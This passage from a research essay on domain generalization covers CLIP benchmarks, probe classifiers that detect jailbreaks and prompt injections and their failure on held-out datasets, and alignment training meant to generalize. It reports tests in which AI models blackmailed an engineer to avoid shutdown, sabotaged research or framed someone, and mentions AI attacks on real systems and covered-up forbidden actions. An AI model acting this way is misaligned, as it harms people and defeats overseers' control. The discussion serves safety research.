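A fairer measure is the accuracy gap between a method and the model trained on the target domain. For CLIPood, the gap is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 points on poorly aligned ones. Camera-trap images account for about two thirds of the 18.7-point gap. On the poorly aligned camera-trap images, CLIPood's accuracy is 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the target-trained model. Without the camera-trap dataset, the gaps are 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 points on poorly aligned ones.

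Teterwak and colleagues report that CLIPood scores 9.0 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning on poorly aligned images and 5.7 points higher on well-aligned ones. CLIPood therefore learns something useful from the training domains, though far less than a model can learn from the target domain itself. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that current methods exploit pretraining and do not learn new features that generalize.

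### Benchmarks with similar domains

An alignment score does not prove whether a domain appeared in CLIP's pretraining data. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, looked for tests that are harder to contaminate. They first measured how unfamiliar the domains in standard benchmarks are relative to one another, and found that domains from the same benchmark cluster closely. Holding one out may therefore be a small shift for a model like CLIP.

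They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet as the average of an image score and a text score, where the text score measures how much the classes differ from ImageNet's. The further away a dataset was, the less it benefited from the fine-tuning ($r = -0.756$). The image score alone had almost no correlation with the benefit ($r = -0.099$), while the text score had a correlation of −0.608. The pattern therefore seems to have more to do with new classes than with new kinds of pictures. This differs from the problem in DomainBed, where the classes stay the same.

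Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a domain. They attached a classifier trained to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image encoder to make the classifier fail, while also training on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve CLIP's other abilities. Compared with a model given only the captioned-image training, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art and from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches.

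This shows that CLIP's accuracy on such pictures can fall a lot, but it doesn't show how well CLIP would have done if it had never seen them. A model that has learned to treat sketches as noise may do worse than one that has never seen a sketch. The forgetting also lowered average accuracy on the 33 other datasets from 49.7% to 45.5%.

Son and colleagues propose a way to fine-tune CLIP that balances invariance with preserving what it learned in pretraining. Making the whole image encoder invariant to the domain gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it erased useful features. Their method therefore trains the encoder to recognize image styles and makes only the final classification step invariant to them. They report that it does significantly better than existing methods on the more distant datasets and about the same on the closer ones.

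### Does scale solve the problem?

A larger training collection can raise accuracy in a supposedly new domain by including that domain. For someone who wants to classify clip art, this is as good as generalization. Arjovsky and colleagues' fictional student proposed the same remedy, data from many domains, for the cow on the beach. But web data only covers domains that appear online often enough, with captions that name the right things. Most of DomainNet's clip art falls in the well-aligned part, probably because clip art is so common online. CLIP without fine-tuning correctly classifies only 4.5% of the poorly aligned camera-trap pictures.

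High benchmark scores therefore can't establish that scale enables a model to handle domains it has not seen. Accuracy on the line is weak evidence for the same reason, because added web data may include examples from both the old domain and the new one. Testing on photographs taken after pretraining would rule out memorized images, but not familiar domains. A convincing test would need a kind of image that was absent from the training data, such as images from a new medical instrument. Both CLIP studies also used models that are small by current standards, so their results don't show how well the largest models would do.

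Specialized methods also fall short for reasons other than contamination. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports a similar shortfall with networks pretrained on smaller collections of video and sound. On one test of recognizing actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, ERM reached 68.9%, the best specialized method 71.0% and a model trained on the target domain 92.8%.

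### Holding out a whole dataset of prompts

Language models pose the same difficulty, but a classifier built on top of one can still be tested on prompts from a source excluded from the classifier's own training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an e-mail or web page for an AI agent to read).

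Fomin combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's internal activations. In ordinary cross-validation, each probe trained and tested on different prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, it trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. (Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out.)

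With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC (how reliably malicious prompts score above harmless ones) fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Three other models also had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation, but on held-out datasets the AUC was 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The gap remained with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which had an AUC of 0.910 on held-out datasets, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B.

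The errors would matter in practice. The Llama-3.1-8B probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new e-mails from the Enron corpus, a collection of real business correspondence, when its training data included other e-mails from that corpus, and 17.4% when it did not. Results for a single dataset also varied widely between language models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

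The most likely explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognize datasets. Six of the held-out datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in cross-validation any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in accuracy averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

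The gap may overstate the problem slightly, because the AUC for held-out datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. Their best cut-offs varied widely, so the same score can mean different things for different probes. The datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious". If so, some of the shift is concept shift, which training on the other datasets could not fix.

### Seven remedies

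To look for unstable features, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 among the top 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend on the cut-off, with Llama's share rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

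Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one (the last in the table) on Gemma. Before any of them, the Llama probe averaged 81.8% accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second classifier can't tell the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
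| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not search exhaustively for good settings. The effect of removing the dataset directions varied greatly across datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a set of e-mail injections and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the dataset directions evidently contained information about attacks too.

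This overlap is expected given the composition of the data. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless prompts, a feature that perfectly detects attacks also distinguishes the datasets. Removing the information that identifies the dataset then also removes the information that identifies attacks. Matching features across domains failed for a similar reason when the label frequencies differed. Invariant risk minimization was not among the seven remedies, but it would have a related problem. The best final step labels everything malicious in a dataset with only attacks, and everything harmless in one with only harmless prompts. No single final step can be optimal in both unless the features already separate attacks from harmless prompts perfectly.

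It is also unclear how much the shortcuts contribute to the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them.

### Training for good behaviour

Developers also want a language model's good behaviour to carry over to situations its training did not include. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Claude and other models had sometimes chosen seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

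Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Some datasets contained dilemmas built like the test scenarios. Another contained conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why.

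| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers that also discuss the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of answers | About 3 million | 19% |

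In the second and third rows of data, the model makes the same choice in similar dilemmas, so the better result must come from something else in the answers. The last row shows that advice on ethical dilemmas does little unless the answers are good.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such dilemmas.

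The 85-million-token dataset appears to include ethical discussion in its answers, yet the model trained on it did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice. Reasons may help only if the situations are varied enough. The advice data also differ from the dilemmas in who has to act and in how Claude wrote the answers, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Although neither resembled the tests, the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

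In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is generalization, but of an easier kind than the broad audit tests, because the agents knew which failure to reduce.

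In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a less favourable assessment from inside Anthropic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so good audit results evidently did not rule out serious failures elsewhere.

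### Is a reason an invariant feature?

The advice to learn the reason rather than the surface pattern sounds like the advice to identify a cow by its shape rather than by the pasture. In a set of dilemmas, the surface pattern might be an e-mail about shutting down the AI, and the reason might be that the action would coerce somebody. The reason is an invariant feature in the sense that coercion bears on whether an action is wrong in an office, a hospital or a bank, while e-mails about a shutdown are a useful warning sign only in certain scenarios.

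However, invariant risk minimization finds stable features by comparing domains, while Kutasov and colleagues' training makes no such comparison and has no penalty for instability. The model learns which feature matters from the explanations, so the knowledge of what is stable comes from the people who wrote the constitution. Their knowledge is closer to the outside assumption that a learner needs when every cow in its training data stands on grass.

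In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that information from outside the fine-tuning examples can determine what a model learns. They trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications, so the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine how the models would generalize.

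But the training might also work without teaching the model to use the right feature. It could make the model more cautious everywhere, or shift it towards playing a kinder character. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and many of the stories that helped were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail.

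An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the reason for an action and its surface pattern independently. Suppose an AI agent can lock an engineer's account. Locking it is wrong if the agent is trying to prevent its own shutdown or get its report in first, but right if the security team has asked for it because of a stolen password. The table shows how three kinds of model would perform.

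| Locking the account is | E-mails about a shutdown | Model that uses the reason | Model that uses the e-mails | Model that never locks accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong | No | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Right | Yes | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right | No | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

The blackmail test resembles only the first row, where all three models do equally well.

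The researchers would train several models on the same scenarios and actions, changing only the explanations. One group would get the true reason, another an equally long and well-written explanation that points to the e-mails, and a third no explanation. If explanations work by identifying the stable feature, only the first group should do well in all four rows. If any thoughtful text improves the model's behavior, the first two groups should do about equally well.

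The researchers could test the link with invariance directly by adding training domains in which the e-mails occur with wrong actions at different rates, as colour does with the label in Colored MNIST. If explanations and varied domains both help the model identify the stable feature, explanations should help less as the domains become more varied. If explanations help just as much with varied domains, they probably work in some other way, such as by changing the model's character.
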